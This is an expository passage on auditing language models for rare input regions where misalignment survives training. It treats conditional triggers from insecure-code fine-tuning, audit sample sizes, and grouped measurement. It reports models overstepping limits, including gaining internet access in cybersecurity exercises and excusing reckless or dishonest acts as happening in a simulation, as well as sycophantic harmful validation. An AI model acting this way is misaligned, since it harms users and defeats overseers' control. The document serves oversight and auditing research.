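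Alignment training that works in most situations can leave bad behavior in a few. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built on the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On a standard set of eight questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked it to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

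Further alignment training reduced the problem but did not remove it. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and one model's misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed a similar dependence on context in 2025 in a model that had gone through RLHF. The GPT-4o experiments used supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad data, and their designers again chose to leave the Python format out of the chat examples. The results show how misaligned behavior can persist in one region after training has corrected it nearly everywhere else.

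### How large a random audit has to be

The simplest way to look for such regions is to draw inputs at random from the target distribution and check the policy's behavior on them. If a region makes up a share P of the distribution, an audit of n inputs misses it with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one input from the region, the audit needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − P) ≈ 3/P.

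If each input has a probability P = 0.001 of falling in a given region, about 3,000 independent inputs give a 95% chance of reaching that region at least once. If there are 100 such regions, about 7,600 inputs give at least a 95% chance of reaching all of them.

An audit can sample inputs from a region without observing bad behavior there. If the region makes up 0.001 of the distribution and the policy misbehaves on a tenth of its inputs, a random audit needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once. After alignment training, GPT-4o misbehaved on 0.41% of requests for the Python format. If those requests also made up 0.001 of the distribution, a random audit would need about 730,000 inputs, whereas a developer who already suspected the format could test it directly with about 730.

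The same arithmetic applies to a sampling floor during training. Suppose a selection rule chooses 95% of each batch of 512 prompts and the other 5% are drawn at random from the pool. Over 1,000 steps, the random draws add up to 25,600 prompts, about 26 of them from a region that makes up one in a thousand prompts in the pool. The floor is practically certain to reach the region, but 26 visits may not be enough to change behavior there. With GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt, a policy that behaves well there 1% of the time would produce only about two groups with mixed rewards. If it behaved well 0.1% of the time, it would have about a 19% chance of producing even one.

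These visits are more useful as an audit. They produce 208 rollouts, so if the policy fails 1% of the time in the region, there is about an 88% chance that at least one rollout fails. The developer will notice only if the reward reflects the failure and the records show which region each prompt came from.

### Quotas and clusters

A developer can get more out of the same budget by dividing the inputs into groups and sampling each group separately. One option is a quota for each region the developer can name. Another is to let software cluster the inputs by similarity and then sample from every cluster, a simpler relative of the hierarchical sampling described earlier. Suppose the budget is 3,000 inputs, and the developer takes 15 from each of 200 named regions or 200 clusters. For a region with a share of 0.001, the methods compare as follows:

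| Audit method | Expected inputs from the region | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3 | 95% |
| Quotas, region on the list | 15 | 100% |
| Quotas, region outside every listed region | 0 | 0% |
| Clustering, region forms its own cluster | 15 | 100% |
| Clustering, region lies inside a cluster with 5% of the data | 0.3 | 26% |

Clustering can do worse than random sampling, because taking equal samples from every cluster gives each input in a large cluster a smaller chance of selection. If the developer chooses half the inputs at random, the chance of including an input from the region is at least 78%, however the inputs are clustered. Even 15 inputs from the region would include a failure only about 79% of the time if the failure rate were 10%, and it takes about 300 inputs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

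*SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for six scientific fields, adds prompts until every scientific term on its list has the same level of coverage. This prevents common terms from crowding out rare ones, but it does not ensure coverage of terms missing from the list.

A quota can also be too coarse. Anthropic regularly tested its models on cybersecurity exercises before release, so it was already covering this region. But it had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Ten yes-or-no features of this kind produce 1,024 combinations, and a quota of 300 inputs for each would require more than 300,000 inputs. Quotas for pairs of features are more manageable, because there are only 180 combinations of values to cover and each input covers 45 of them. An audit based on pairs could still miss a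 failure that requires three features together.

Clustering doesn't need a list, but the clusters depend on what the software treats as similar. If it groups prompts mainly by topic, it will probably put a request for career advice in the form of a Python string with other requests for career advice. The feature that triggers the bad behavior then has no cluster of its own.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests a measure that does not require dividing the inputs into groups. Before fine-tuning a model on bad behavior, the researchers recorded its middle-layer activations for each prompt. The further a test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts, the less the fine-tuning affected the model's answer. If alignment training works the same way, it affects answers to distant prompts least, and an audit could start with those prompts. A developer could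 compute the average from only the prompts that contributed to updates, so that it reflects the effective training distribution.

This measure can mislead when the training prompts are mixed. If half are chat and half are code, their average lies in between, and a prompt near that average may resemble neither. Distance to the nearest training prompts would avoid this. The results with Claude also cast some doubt on the measure, because training on advice chats that looked very different from the tests improved behavior on those tests. The chats may have been closer to the tests in the model's activations than in wording, but Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this.

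### Measuring behavior by region

An audit by group also has to report its results by group. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on simulated conversations. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful validation, such as encouragement to start smoking, and the other half roughly rewarded good advice. The researchers scored harmful responses separately for each group and used the difference as their main measure. They built the bad incentive into one group's feedback, and both groups received plenty of training.

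Larger models acting as therapists treated the two groups more alike (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the largest gap during training), but larger models giving advice as general assistants had larger gaps (+0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict the gap. The exception, a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), predicted it well in the advice setting. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat a particular group of users after RL.

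To estimate an overall rate from grouped samples, a developer must weight each group by its share of the inputs. If the audit chooses inputs adaptively with known probabilities, an estimator such as LURE can estimate the overall rate. Anthropic used grouped sampling to look for training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its environment was simulated. It graded episodes sampled from families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family.

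About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes showed this behavior, so a random audit would have needed about 12,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Most cases came from certain tasks that used a computer's graphical interface. In the related task families, the rate early in training was 0.65%, so an audit of those families would have needed only about 460 episodes for the same chance.

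### Searching for failures directly

Developers can also search all the transcripts they have. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. Such a search can catch very rare events, but only if they leave traces that the first scan can detect. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

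Old transcripts contain only situations that have already arisen. In July 2026, Anthropic described a way to test models in new ones. Its researchers think of deployments in which a failure would plausibly cause harm, simulate them, and run models through the simulations with Petri, the company's open-source auditing tool. This can reach combinations of circumstances that random sampling would almost never produce, as long as someone thinks of them.

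Failure rates in such simulations are hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. But the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior, and Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions occur in real use. Without that information, importance weights cannot convert the 82% into a failure rate for deployment.
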